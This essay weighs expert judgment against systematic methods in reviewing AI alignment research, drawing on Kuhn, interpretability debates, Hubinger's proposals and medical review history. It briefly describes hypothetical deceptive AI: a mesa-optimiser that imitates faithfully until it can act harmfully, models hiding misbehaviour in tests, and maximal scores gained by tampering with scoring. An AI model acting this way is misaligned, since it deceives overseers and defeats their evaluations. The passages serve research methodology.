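# The case for expert judgment in reviewing AI alignment research

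## What a research review does, and why alignment is called pre-paradigmatic

AI alignment research is the technical study of how to keep the aims and behaviour of highly capable AI systems compatible with human values, even under attack or in situations unlike their training. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) defines it in roughly these terms and treats it as part of AI safety, a broader field that also covers company procedures and government standards. Alignment researchers publish their work in papers, forum posts, blog posts and social media threads, and hardly anyone reads all of it. People who want to know the state of the field therefore turn to reviews, which gather and describe the work of a year or a subfield.

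Most reviews of AI alignment research are the work of one person or a small group, who choose what to cover and say what they think of it. Defenders of this practice argue that a field without agreed problems or measures of success cannot be summarised any other way. Critics reply that readers cannot check the choices. Who is right depends partly on what a review is for, and partly on whether alignment really lacks such agreement.

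*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), part of an annual series, is written for new researchers looking for their options, policy staff who need to know whom to ask, and funders who want to see what is already funded. Each entry covers a research agenda, a line of work with a common aim or method that usually spans several papers and people. A writer known as Larks reviewed organisations in a separate series for private donors.

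### Listing, explaining and rating

A research review can list existing work, explain it, or rate it. Newcomers mostly need the explanation, while donors mostly need the rating. Many reviews do all three together, so readers can easily miss that the reviewer uses judgment at a different point in each.

Listing alignment research requires judgment about what counts as alignment research. For the 2025 edition of the Shallow Review, Arb Research, the firm that produces the series, left out security, misuse, policy and general tests of capability. It used only public information and admitted to capturing mostly "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which one can already write a paper. The boundary of the wider field of AI safety is also unsettled. A simple definition in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, but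 safety researchers often treat work that fits this definition as marginal or as outside the field. Where the boundary falls affects the field's priorities and whose concerns are heard, but readers of a finished list cannot see what was left out.

A reviewer explaining a research agenda has to say what it is for, and the people working on it may never have agreed on that. Arb Research gives most entries a "theory of change", a short account of how the work would make AI safer if it succeeded. For "iterative alignment", the AI companies' ordinary practice of adjusting a model by optimising its outputs, the account is a long list of assumptions, including that progress is generally smooth and that a model will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt. An engineer at one of those companies might accept half of them, and another fair-minded reviewer could have read the same papers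 and listed different ones.

Rating research requires a standard for judging it. If the reviewer and reader share that standard, rating can be close to reading off a score. Otherwise, a rating combines the reviewer's opinion about what matters with an opinion about who is doing it well, and a reader who disagrees with the rating cannot tell which opinion to dispute.

Reviews also differ in how their authors choose the material:

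- In a **narrative review** the author selects and interprets sources by judgment, without a fixed procedure. It would suit the question "How have researchers' hopes of reading a model's goals from its internal workings changed since 2020?"
- In a **systematic review** the authors state their question, their search and their inclusion criteria in advance, so that others can repeat the work. Inclusion criteria are the written rules that decide which works a review covers. A suitable question is "Does a given kind of safety training lower the rate at which chatbots comply with jailbreaks?", jailbreaks being prompts that people design to get round a model's refusals.
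- In a **scoping review** the authors map by stated rules what work exists, without pooling the results into one answer. "Which methods for detecting deception in language models have researchers tried, and on which models?" is a scoping question.

Results on the jailbreak question can be pooled only if different teams measured compliance in comparable ways. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, thought young fields lacked this kind of agreement.

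### Kuhn on science before a paradigm

In *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used "paradigm" for a scientific achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that was impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them problems to solve. Researchers who learn their subject from the same achievement share rules and standards and seldom argue about fundamentals. Kuhn called the work they then do "normal science".

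Optics before Newton had no shared paradigm. One school took light to be particles given off by bodies, another a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third an interaction between the medium and something the eye sends out. Each school emphasized the observations its theory explained best, and either added ad hoc explanations for the rest or left them for later. Writers had "no standard set of methods or of phenomena" that they all had to use and explain, so each started again from the foundations and wrote as much to answer the other schools as to explain light.

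The study of electricity in the early eighteenth century was in a similar state, although most of the experimenters read one another's work. Some thought attraction was fundamental and repulsion was a sort of mechanical rebound. Others considered the two equally fundamental. A third group, who thought of electricity as a fluid, started from conduction and then had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion.

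The most important part of Kuhn's account for reviewing is his claim that without a paradigm, or at least a candidate for one, every fact that might bear on a subject is likely to seem equally relevant. Natural histories of heat in the style of Francis Bacon listed heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps. Almost all early writers on electricity failed to mention that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again. The bounce, which is caused by electrical repulsion, seemed to them a mechanical effect. A writer needs some beliefs about theory and method to select or criticise anything. If the field does not supply them, they come from elsewhere, perhaps from philosophy, another science, or "personal and historical accident".

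Several believers in the electrical fluid tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did the most to persuade the other schools, rather than any effort by the schools to explain themselves to each other, though his theory never quite accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. From then on, electricians agreed on which experiments were worth doing.

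In a pre-paradigmatic field, in this sense, researchers do not yet share problems, methods or standards for what counts as progress. In the preface to the same book, Kuhn called his distinction between pre-paradigm and post-paradigm periods much too schematic, since each early school follows something much like a paradigm of its own. He also wrote that a field's first specialist journals and societies usually appear with its first paradigm, but he exempted medicine, technology and law because they exist to meet an outside need. Alignment resembles medicine in that respect, so its workshops and fellowship programmes are poor evidence that it has a paradigm.

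### Whether the label fits alignment

Some of the evidence that alignment is pre-paradigmatic is one close observer's impression. When Gavin Leech of Arb Research entered the field, people warned that it was pre-paradigmatic. In the first Shallow Review, in 2023, Leech judged that they had been right, because the active research agendas had changed completely in the five years since. According to a footnote, the turnover was total unless agendas are grouped under vague headings such as "ontology identification" (roughly, working out how an AI system conceives of the world), and Leech suspected that a couple of the 2023 agendas would still be around in 2028. The same review calls the field as a whole "only-partially paradigmatic".

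Rapid turnover in methods does not by itself show that alignment is pre-paradigmatic, because a field can replace its methods every few years and still agree on how to judge them. Researchers in image recognition did this when they tested one design after another on the same public dataset. Turnover in alignment may also have slowed. In 2023, Leech listed AI control (protocols for getting useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert them), steering a model by editing its internal activations, and reverse-engineering networks, and all three are still on Arb Research's 2025 list. The 2025 list also includes newer areas, such as the study of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow antisocial task makes it misbehave generally. Two years is a short period to judge by, but the overlap shows that the field did not start over in that time.

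Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (the theory of what agents and goals are), defines a pre-paradigmatic field in *Pre-paradigmatic* as one with no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. Alignment researchers still agree on more than Kuhn's opticians did. According to Dovetail, they largely agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems that need a paradigm.

The liveliest dispute concerns mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024) compares this work to the near-random fact-gathering Kuhn described, and supports the comparison with a thought experiment about microprocessors. A researcher who disabled a microprocessor's parts one at a time, as interpretability researchers do with networks, would learn very little about how it works, even though engineers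 understand it completely.

Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues instead that mechanistic interpretability inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of brain-like networks. It took from them the idea that a network represents things across many neurons at once, the method of intervening on a part to see what changes, and the standard for a publishable result. For example, finding a neuron that responds to one celebrity counts as a contribution in either a brain or a language model. Sharkey argues that the field is now in crisis, Kuhn's term for the stage at which unsolved anomalies pile up and people argue about fundamentals again. The dominant method breaks a network's activity into many "features", but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Sharkey concedes that someone who sees interpretability as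 a branch of machine learning could fairly call it pre-paradigmatic.

Whether alignment is pre-paradigmatic or in crisis matters less to a reviewer than to a historian, because researchers in a crisis have also stopped agreeing on what a good result is. They still share a vocabulary and a set of known anomalies, which should make their work easier to list and explain, but not much easier to rate.

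*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third team later showed that each was partly right and that their methods differed too much for the results to be compared. Even small choices of method can change a result. In activation patching, a common technique, a researcher runs a model on a corrupted prompt, swaps in one component's activity from a run on the clean prompt, and scores the component by how much of the original behaviour returns. Measuring that return in probabilities instead of the model's raw output scores can reverse the ranking of which components matter. Lan and colleagues are campaigning for common guidelines, so they have a reason to stress the disorder, but the contradictory papers are still evidence against the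 view that the standards are already in place.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also write, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability, that the field's scope and standards are still evolving. They sort its researchers into six orientations with different goals. Some want a complete account of a network's mechanisms, while others want whatever helps on a measurable proxy for a safety problem. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that none of four common families of methods is at once falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behaviour. A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, complains that the field has separate standards for understanding and for successful intervention, and that the second displaces the first.

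Outside interpretability there are places where the label hardly fits at all. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), set AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, among them deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. Each failure came with three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve on. On each benchmark a method earned the share of the gap that it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect one:

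(method's score − baseline) ÷ (perfect score − baseline)

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method with no gain on one benchmark scored zero overall. This let them compare the agents' methods with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on one scale. Work on a known puzzle with a common test is close to what Kuhn meant by normal science. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because they are measurable. They contrast them with scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check) and with getting a model to reveal what it knows, where success is much harder to judge.

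Benchmarks also allow claims about the whole field that would have made little sense without them. The blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) offers its author's intuition that more capable models have so far also been more aligned "across multiple measures", though the improvement falls short of what the higher stakes require.

Navaie doubts that measures of this type can provide strong evidence. Unlike mainstream AI researchers, who show what a system can do, alignment researchers have to show what it will not do, and a model that behaves well in tests may be hiding something. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. With ten papers and one coder, the true share of independently checked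 work could be as high as 28%, which would still leave most of the literature unchecked.

In 2026, "only-partially paradigmatic" describes alignment better than "pre-paradigmatic" does. Researchers who study misbehaviour in current models share a set of tests. Interpretability researchers share concepts but disagree about standards. Researchers who work on overseeing systems more capable than people share little beyond the questions.

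### Cruxes and research taste

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differing views on whether the behaviour of today's models in tests is a good guide to the behaviour of far more capable ones. This question is a crux, meaning that changing a reviewer's mind about it would change their conclusion. A reviewer who thinks present behaviour is a good guide will count a higher benchmark score as progress in alignment, while one who thinks it is a poor guide may see little more than a better product.

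Researchers cannot yet run the experiment that would settle this, but they still have to choose what to work on. Those who seem to choose well get a reputation for research taste, the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing, though they often can't state the rule they use. Similarly, a practised cook can read two recipes for the same cake and tell which one will disappoint before baking either. The cook may point to the amount of flour as the reason, but still have no rule for judging the next two recipes.

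## The argument that alignment reviews need an expert's judgment

If good researchers often can't state the rule behind their choices, a reviewer who works only by written rules may lose something that they know. Defenders of expert reviews go further, and hold that nobody can usefully review alignment research without an expert's judgment. They mostly make the case in pieces. Put together, it has four premises:

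1. Alignment researchers have no agreed questions. Inclusion criteria follow from a question, so a reviewer has nothing to derive them from.
2. Alignment researchers have no common outcome to measure, so a reviewer cannot pool their results.
3. Alignment researchers have no settled vocabulary, so keyword searches miss relevant work.
4. Authors overrate their own ideas, so readers need an informed outsider's opinion.

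The conclusion is that a useful review has to rest on the judgment of someone who knows the field well.

In medicine, a reviewer can derive inclusion criteria from the review's question. If the question is whether a drug lowers blood pressure in adults over sixty, the reviewer already knows which patients, treatments and measurements to include. A reviewer can derive almost no such criteria from the question of which work is most likely to keep a highly capable AI system safe.

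The premise about pooling holds for only part of the field. It does not hold for research on kinds of misbehaviour that have benchmarks, such as the work of Chen and colleagues.

Support for the premise about authors is mixed. Rohin Shah considered the opinions the key feature of his Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research. But most authors in Navaie's small sample took their own limitations seriously, though readers who wanted a second opinion had to look elsewhere.

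Defenders of expert judgment want an expert especially to find the cruxes of disagreement between research agendas, tell promising work from dead ends, and connect ideas that appear under different names.

### Finding cruxes

A reviewer can describe fifty agendas accurately without explaining why their supporters disagree. To address this, one commenter on the 2023 Shallow Review suggested an "extremely opinionated survey" that would pick one perspective on the whole field and use it to describe every agenda by its cruxes and assumptions. The commenter thought that alignment already had plenty of perspectives but little convergence between the people who held them. Experiments cannot yet settle many of the cruxes, and often nobody has worked out what the cruxes are or whether two people who use different words mean the same thing.

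The commenter acknowledged that such a review would take a long time, that its authors would need a deep understanding of every agenda, that some agendas would get much more space than others, and that it would never be the definitive alignment survey. Another commenter had written about three opinionated assessments of other people's agendas, and each took roughly 100 hours just to state the disagreement clearly. At that rate, assessing eleven agendas would take more than six months of full-time work.

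Others in the discussion preferred a wiki or shared document in which researchers describe their own work. This would take less effort and probably be more accurate about details, but each researcher would still write in their own terms.

Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already made a comparison of this kind on a smaller scale. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asked the same four questions about each of eleven plans:

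- **Outer alignment:** if training produced a model that really was pursuing the training objective, would people like that model?
- **Inner alignment:** how could the training procedure guarantee that the model pursues that objective and not some other one?
- **Training competitiveness:** could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford this way of training without losing the lead?
- **Performance competitiveness:** would the finished system do the things for which people want advanced AI?

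One of the eleven plans is imitative amplification with intermittent oversight. It starts with a model, M, and a person who answers questions with M's help, a pair Hubinger calls Amp(M). Developers train M to imitate Amp(M), the person then works with the improved M, and the cycle repeats. With perfect imitation and unlimited training, M would answer as an enormous tree of people would if they could all consult one another. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Amp(M) provides the oversight by inspecting M for signs of deception whenever the target of the imitation changes.

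STEM AI is another, much simpler plan. Developers train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics problems, and use transparency tools (methods for reading a model's internal workings) to check that it does not represent anything else. The model should then contain little information about people, which should make it worse at tricking them.

Hubinger's answers for the two plans were roughly these:

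| | Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | STEM AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Depends on whether the tree of people is itself aligned, and so on who they are and how they answer | Probably fails in the limit, where the best problem-solvers would have goals at odds with people's |
| Inner alignment | Depends on whether the overseer can catch deception before the model learns to hide it | Depends on keeping the model's thinking inside its subjects, though it might still create other models that think outside them |
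| Training competitiveness | Likely to be good for reasoning and poor for fine motor control. Fails if the models are too opaque to pass inspection | Depends on how hard science problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics, which was unclear in 2020 |
| Performance competitiveness | Depends on whether people can always break a hard task into easier ones | Could bring huge benefits, such as cures for major diseases, but could not help to align later systems |

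Answers like these can split a general disagreement into narrower ones. One critic of amplification may believe that a flash of insight can't be divided among many people, while another may doubt only that an overseer can outwit a model that is hiding something. Different evidence would change their minds. For STEM AI, the judgment depends largely on what the first advanced systems are for. The plan may be acceptable to people who want cures, but those who want help aligning the next system should worry, because new technology from a STEM AI could make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer.

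Hubinger's comparison was open to dispute despite his expertise. He warned that he had picked a particular version of each plan, which its creators might not endorse, and he listed what he had left out, including any approach outside machine learning. His only explanation for choosing these eleven plans was that they were some of the leading candidates. One reader on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, was puzzled by the choice, since recombining the same components would yield many more plans. The reader proposed placing plans along six dimensions, such as how much they rely on human supervision or on reading a model's internals.

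Shah welcomed the comparison but questioned its standard for outer alignment, which concerns a model that does as well as possible on its training objective. Shah pointed out that for almost any real objective, the best possible score arguably comes from tampering with the scoring, and that this may not matter in practice. Hubinger had written down all four criteria, so Shah could object to one and leave the others alone.

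### Telling promising work from dead ends

Reviewers often have to judge an agenda before it has produced much, and they can start by examining the few results it has. In a set of forum notes called *leogao's Shortform*, a machine-learning researcher who posts as leogao advises looking for bugs before fitting a theory to surprising data. In leogao's experience, most papers don't replicate, and most techniques look good only because the baseline, the simpler method they are compared with, is weak. For example, if a technique makes a model more honest by editing its internal activity, a strong baseline would be to ask for honesty in the prompt. A reviewer who knows the area will notice when such a comparison is missing, which a newcomer impressed by the improvement may not.

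In the notes, leogao also warns that most techniques that sound plausible don't work, but that a really good idea can take many tries before it does. For a reviewer, plausibility is therefore only weak evidence that an agenda will work, and an agenda that has failed twice may still be sound.

With so little to learn from results, a reviewer can turn to the plan behind the work. A "training story", a later framework of Hubinger's, describes what sort of model the developers want and why their training would produce it. *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories*, which came out of a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, applies this framework to some of the eleven plans. Hubinger's earlier assessment of imitative amplification carried over with little change. A plan to train agents in surroundings that reward cooperation, and then inspect them with transparency tools,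 did badly because it seemed to describe no internal algorithm that would keep the agents cooperative once they left those surroundings. STEM AI also lacked a clear account of the model it was supposed to produce. The writer admits to inexperience and a fairly shallow understanding of the plans, so the verdicts are tentative. Still, a reviewer can point to a missing step in a plan before anyone has run an experiment.

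The same post suggests three questions about any piece of research: whether its value depends on starting now, whether the final AI system's safety would depend on it, and whether it would still be useful if the overall plan changed. Transparency tools did well on all three. Nearly every plan could use them, and researchers have to develop them step by step, so a late start would be hard to make up. But the same tools would also help people build more capable AI sooner, which was a serious drawback.

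The reader who proposed the six dimensions also suggested splitting the judgment in two. A reviewer would first estimate how much a plan would help if certain assumptions about future AI were true, and then how likely those assumptions are. For example, an agenda might be very valuable if models learn to deceive their trainers. Two reviewers could think equally well of the research, but one recommends it because he puts the chance of such deception at 30%, while the other puts it at 1% and does not. A single overall rating would not show readers that the reviewers disagree about the future of AI.

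Even with answers to all these questions, a reviewer has to decide how much each one should count, and may be unable to explain the decision. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. They can pick out a familiar face among thousands, for example, without being able to say how. Polanyi thought that scientists rely on similar knowledge when they recognise a good problem. If so, part of an expert's judgment will never get into a list of criteria. But a reviewer may wait years to learn whether an agenda was a dead end, whereas people find out almost at once whether they have recognised a face. The ability to recognise faces therefore does not show that experts can recognise promising agendas, and evidence is needed on how often their picks turn out well.

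### Connecting ideas under different names

The best example of the vocabulary problem comes from Larks's 2021 review of AI safety organisations and concerns *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, in which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed a program that learns to act as a human demonstrator would. Most theory on such programs assumes that the world restarts after a mistake, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues wanted guarantees for a world that never restarts.

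Their program, the imitator, keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and ranks them by how well they fit what the demonstrator has done so far. It takes the most plausible few seriously. For each possible action, it then uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives:

P(imitator takes action *a*) = the smallest P(*a*) among the top models

These minimums usually add up to less than 1. The imitator spends what is left over on asking for help:

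P(imitator asks the demonstrator) = 1 − the sum of the minimums over all actions

In a toy example, the demonstrator chooses restaurants for a travel agency's fussy clients. At one point the top models gave one recommendation probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used 0.11. When the models' probabilities differ widely, the imitator mostly asks for help, and it asks less often as evidence accumulates. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever left.

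Cohen and colleagues proved that events that are very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely with the imitator in charge. This holds with high probability if the true demonstrator is among the candidate models and the programmers set the cut-off for "plausible" well.

This matters particularly to alignment researchers because they worry about mesa-optimisers, learned systems that pursue goals of their own. Suppose one of the top models is a mesa-optimiser that copies the demonstrator perfectly until it detects a chance to do harm, then gives the harmful action a high probability. The true demonstrator would almost never take that action, so the minimum probability across the top models stays close to zero, and the imitator asks for help.

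*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a forum post announcing a paper, is tagged "Mesa-Optimization" and "Inner Alignment", and Larks thought it made the paper's connection to these topics quite clear. Larks noted that the paper itself never uses the string "mesa", "perhaps because of reviewers", and found that this omission made its significance much harder to understand. The paper's keywords are "Bayesian Sequence Prediction", "Imitation Learning", "Active Learning" and "General Environments". A journal search for "mesa-optimisation" would miss it, and a search for "imitation learning" would return it among many papers on robots and driving.

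The wording has kept shifting since. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) rebut six arguments that advanced imitators could cause human extinction, and they call one of them the "Deceptive Alignment Argument". In another version of the abstract, they describe most of these arguments as sharing a story about "a subroutine within" the learner. Someone searching for this work would have to know that all three terms can refer to much the same worry.

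The example supports the premise that keyword searches can miss important work, but it is weaker evidence that readers need an expert reviewer to make up for what the searches miss. One of the paper's authors had already explained the connection publicly, and anyone browsing the forum by tag could have found the explanation. Larks contributed by reading the post and the paper together and telling donors about the link.

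The same case is some evidence against the premise that authors overrate their ideas. "Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem" is a bold title, but in the paper Cohen and colleagues call their imitator only "relatively 'safe'". They also name its main weaknesses, including that no computer model of a person will ever match the person exactly. Larks, an outsider who thought the paper excellent, had doubts about the assumption that a model could, but this added little to what the authors had already conceded.

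### The general defence of narrative reviews

Expert judgment has defenders in established fields too. Greenhalgh, Thorne and Malterud (2018), in *Time to challenge the spurious hierarchy of systematic over narrative reviews?*, defend it in medicine, where researchers agree on far more than they do in alignment. They accept that a systematic review may be the best way to answer a narrow question about treating one disease in one group of patients, but they object that people have come to treat "systematic" as another word for "good". A systematic reviewer may cut thousands of studies down to a handful before starting to think about what they mean, and the procedure doesn't help the reviewer judge whether the question was worth asking. They argue that readers need an expert's interpretation when a problem calls for clarification and insight more than for data.

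Their main example is telehealth for heart failure, the monitoring and treatment of patients at a distance. One of the three authors found 32 systematic reviews of it, seven reviews of those reviews and six very large trials. Almost all called for more trials on the same narrow question of how large the effect is. By reading the literature interpretively, the author found questions researchers had neglected, such as what patients wanted, what other illnesses they had, and which organisational and regulatory obstacles kept clinics from adopting telehealth. More trials comparing patients with and without telehealth were unlikely to explain why so few clinics used it.

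Similarly, a team reviewing alignment research could pool hundreds of results on how well chatbots resist jailbreaks without ever asking whether we can learn much from them about far more capable systems. The telehealth case shows that careful reviewers can follow every rule and keep returning to a question that matters less than related ones. It does not show that the interpretive reviewer, who is also one of the people making the argument, gave correct answers.

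The main objection to narrative reviews is that an author can cherry-pick evidence for a favourite view. In medicine, it became clear in the 1980s how error-prone unsystematic reviews can be, according to *Seventy-Five Trials and Eleven Systematic Reviews a Day*. Greenhalgh and colleagues call the objection legitimate, but answer that a good narrative reviewer selects evidence "judiciously and purposively", focusing on the questions that matter for policy. However, readers may not be able to tell judicious selection from cherry-picking, because in both cases they see works that fit the conclusion and don't see the works the author passed over.

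Greenhalgh and colleagues give a better answer elsewhere in the article. They argue that every reviewer has a point of view, and that reviewers should therefore be "transparently positioned", so that readers can understand why they chose their perspective and method of selection. This defence applies mainly to reviewers who explain their choices.

People can easily leave out that condition when they repeat the argument. *Informed wisdom trumps rigid rules when it comes to medical evidence*, a Science News column by Tom Siegfried, likens systematic reviews to recommendations from Amazon's computers and narrative reviews to birthday presents from old friends. Old friends choose good presents because they know the recipient. But most readers of an alignment review have never met the reviewer, and the reviewer doesn't know which assumptions they hold.

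Some medical researchers have tried to hold reviewers' judgment to written standards. *SANRA* is a scale for rating the quality of narrative reviews. Its developers expect such reviews to remain important even though systematic reviews do better on specific questions. Gough (2013), in *Meta-narrative and realist reviews*, discusses publication standards for two kinds of interpretive review. Meta-narrative reviewers trace how a research tradition developed, and realist reviewers ask which mechanisms produce an outcome in which circumstances. Standards like these give readers specific things to check, but they don't guarantee a good review, and the reviewer still has to interpret the research.

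### What follows from the premises

If the four premises are broadly right, somebody has to use judgment in reviewing alignment research. It does not follow that one person should do it, or that the reasons should go unrecorded.

When a field has no agreed questions, a reviewer has to choose one and can say which. A reviewer who picks "Which methods for detecting deception have researchers tried?" can derive inclusion criteria from it much as a medical reviewer would, and readers who would have preferred another question can see where they disagree. Reviewers can't pool results without a common outcome, but a scoping review doesn't require pooling. An expert who knows that "mesa-optimisation" and "deceptive alignment" often lead to the same literature can add both terms to a list that other people can search with. In each case the expert contributes knowledge that a beginner lacks and writes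 it down.

The premise that authors overrate their own work also counts against relying on a single reviewer. Alignment is a small field, and an outsider who knows enough to judge an agenda may be working on a rival one. Such a reviewer could overrate their own agenda for the same reasons. If two reviewers favoured different approaches, readers could at least see which verdicts depend on the reviewer's approach. The forum post on imitation learning drew 123 comments, many from Christiano and others from Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher. Cohen replied throughout. Larks linked to the discussion, so donors did not have to take one favourable opinion on trust.

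The case for a single author is strongest for opinionated surveys, which are valuable because they describe everything in one consistent set of terms. A committee would probably compromise on those terms. A field could still have several such surveys, each by someone with a different perspective. The obstacle is the time required, perhaps 100 hours for every agenda.

Lack of time is also the best excuse for leaving reasons out, since a reviewer with a full-time job and a hundred papers to read cannot defend every choice at length. Polanyi's point about tacit knowledge is a weaker excuse, because people can record a judgment that they cannot explain. The cook who has no rule for judging recipes can still write down which of two cakes will turn out worse before baking either. A reviewer can likewise spend an afternoon listing the agendas they considered and rejected, with a rough level of confidence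 for each.

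## The argument for search and inclusion rules that anyone can check

Critics of expert reviews in alignment can point to medicine, where experts once wrote the reviews and seldom explained how they had chosen their evidence. When researchers compared those experts' advice with the results of trials, the two did not always match.

In the mid-1980s Andrew Oxman, then a master's student at McMaster University, asked medical editors how they judged the reviews they published. Guyatt and Oxman (2009) recall in *Medicine’s methodological debt to the social sciences* that most editors relied on experts and had no standards for methods. One explained that by choosing qualified authors the journal monitored the quality of manuscripts "before they are even written". Another required authors to use scientific methods and describe them, and as a result published very few reviews. Earlier, as a family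 doctor in a remote community, Oxman had relied on the prestige of the author, institution or journal to answer controversial questions, which didn't help when equally prestigious people disagreed. A newcomer who reads two alignment reviews with opposite conclusions has much the same problem.

Mulrow (1987), in *The medical review article*, checked fifty reviews published in four major medical journals in 1985 and 1986 against eight criteria. One review met six criteria, 32 met four or five, and 17 met three. Forty had a clear purpose and 37 a clear conclusion, but only one explained how its author had found, selected and checked the evidence. Huth, who was editor of the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, admits in *The dependence of medical practitioners on medical reviews* to rejecting Mulrow's paper at first, then publishing it with an editorial that called for more rigour. Reviewing habits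 changed slowly. McAlister, Clark and colleagues (1999), in *The medical review article revisited*, examined all 158 clinical reviews that six general medical journals published in 1996. Two met all ten of their criteria, and the median review met one.

Poor reporting does not prove that the advice was bad. A 1992 study of heart attack treatments by Elliott Antman, Thomas Chalmers and three colleagues gave better evidence on that. Drummond Rennie, who handled the paper as a journal editor, and Iain Chalmers describe it in the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*. Antman's team used cumulative meta-analysis, which pools all the existing trials again each time a new one appears, to find the year when the evidence for each treatment first became convincing. They then looked up what experts had recommended in review articles and textbook chapters over 30 years.

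More than half of the experts began recommending thrombolytic drugs, which dissolve clots, only 13 years after pooled trials could have shown that they worked. Patients given these drugs had 22% lower odds of dying (odds ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.90). Seven years after the trials had established this benefit beyond reasonable doubt, 14 reviews still left the treatment out or called it experimental. Most reviewers took ten years to recommend antiplatelet drugs, which stop clots from forming. Several experts also kept recommending treatments that did not prevent deaths or might cause them.

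These experts knew their field well and agreed that the goal was to prevent deaths, yet most of them missed what the trials showed. Antman's team had hindsight and a technique that the earlier reviewers lacked. Nobody can run the same comparison for most of alignment, because there are no trials with a common outcome to pool. Critics can reasonably say that this makes an alignment expert's mistakes harder to catch, but we can't infer from the heart attack study how common those mistakes are.

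Oxman and Guyatt (1993) reported in *The Science of Reviewing Research* that the more expertise reviewers had in a subject, the less rigorous their reviews of it tended to be. They suspected that experts started with stronger opinions and spent less time on the work. Oxman and Guyatt had earlier developed an index for rating reviews, and they and their colleagues had tested it with nine judges, from research assistants to experts in methodology. The judges mostly agreed well. An index like this rates methods, though, and an expert who writes a review from memory may still reach the right answer. The main shortcoming McMaster faculty found in the index was that applying it required judgment.

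### How a systematic review works

Systematic reviewers try to limit these biases by dividing the work into steps and writing down the rules for each before they start. They might use this method to find out whether a certain kind of safety training makes chatbots comply with fewer jailbreaks.

Reviewers first fix the question, so that they can't later switch to one whose answer they prefer. They name the systems (for example, chatbots), the treatment (the safety training), the comparison (the same models without it) and the outcome (the share of harmful requests that a model answers). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review of structured arguments that an AI system is safe, also fixed the context by accepting only works that explicitly connected AI systems with such arguments. This ruled out general writing on AI ethics and governance.

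Next they write a search string, a formula of keywords to run in several databases. For the jailbreak question it might be:

("chatbot*" OR "language model*") AND ("jailbreak*" OR "adversarial prompt*") AND "training"

Reviewers who work from memory tend to include papers by people they know, whereas a search also finds papers by strangers. For example, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) searched for combinations of keywords for the technology, for safety and for languages such as Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba, and found about 1,500 papers.

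Two people then apply the inclusion criteria separately, first to titles and abstracts and later to full texts. A tired or partisan reader may reject a good paper, but a second reader is less likely to make the same mistake. For *The Moral Check* (2026), a review of AI governance, two reviewers independently screened 2,914 records, rejected 2,396 and looked for the full texts of the other 518. A senior researcher settled their disagreements. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, lists among its limitations that a single reviewer did all the screening. Readers can still see why the reviewer rejected 24 records on their titles and abstracts. Nine, for example, were about older planning software without a language model.

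The reviewers extract the same information from each remaining paper, using the same form. In the jailbreak example, they would record which model each team tested, which jailbreaks it tried, who judged the answers, and how often the model refused harmless requests. Without a form, reviewers may note the striking results and pass over the awkward ones. Navaie has registered a plan to use this safeguard in a larger study of alignment papers. Two people would look for the same five features in at least 30 papers from four subfields and report how well they agreed.

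The reviewers also judge each study's methods by criteria they chose in advance, because people find flaws more readily in studies whose conclusions they dislike. For example, the reviewers might decide to mark down any study that tested the training only on jailbreaks the developers already knew about.

Finally they combine the results. The simplest formula is a weighted average:

pooled effect = (w₁ × effect₁ + w₂ × effect₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

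Each study's weight *w* is 1 divided by the variance of its estimate, so more precise studies count for more. The reviewers cannot give a favourite study extra weight without breaking their own rule. If the studies differ too much to average, the reviewers can still list all the results in one table.

### What the method finds in AI safety

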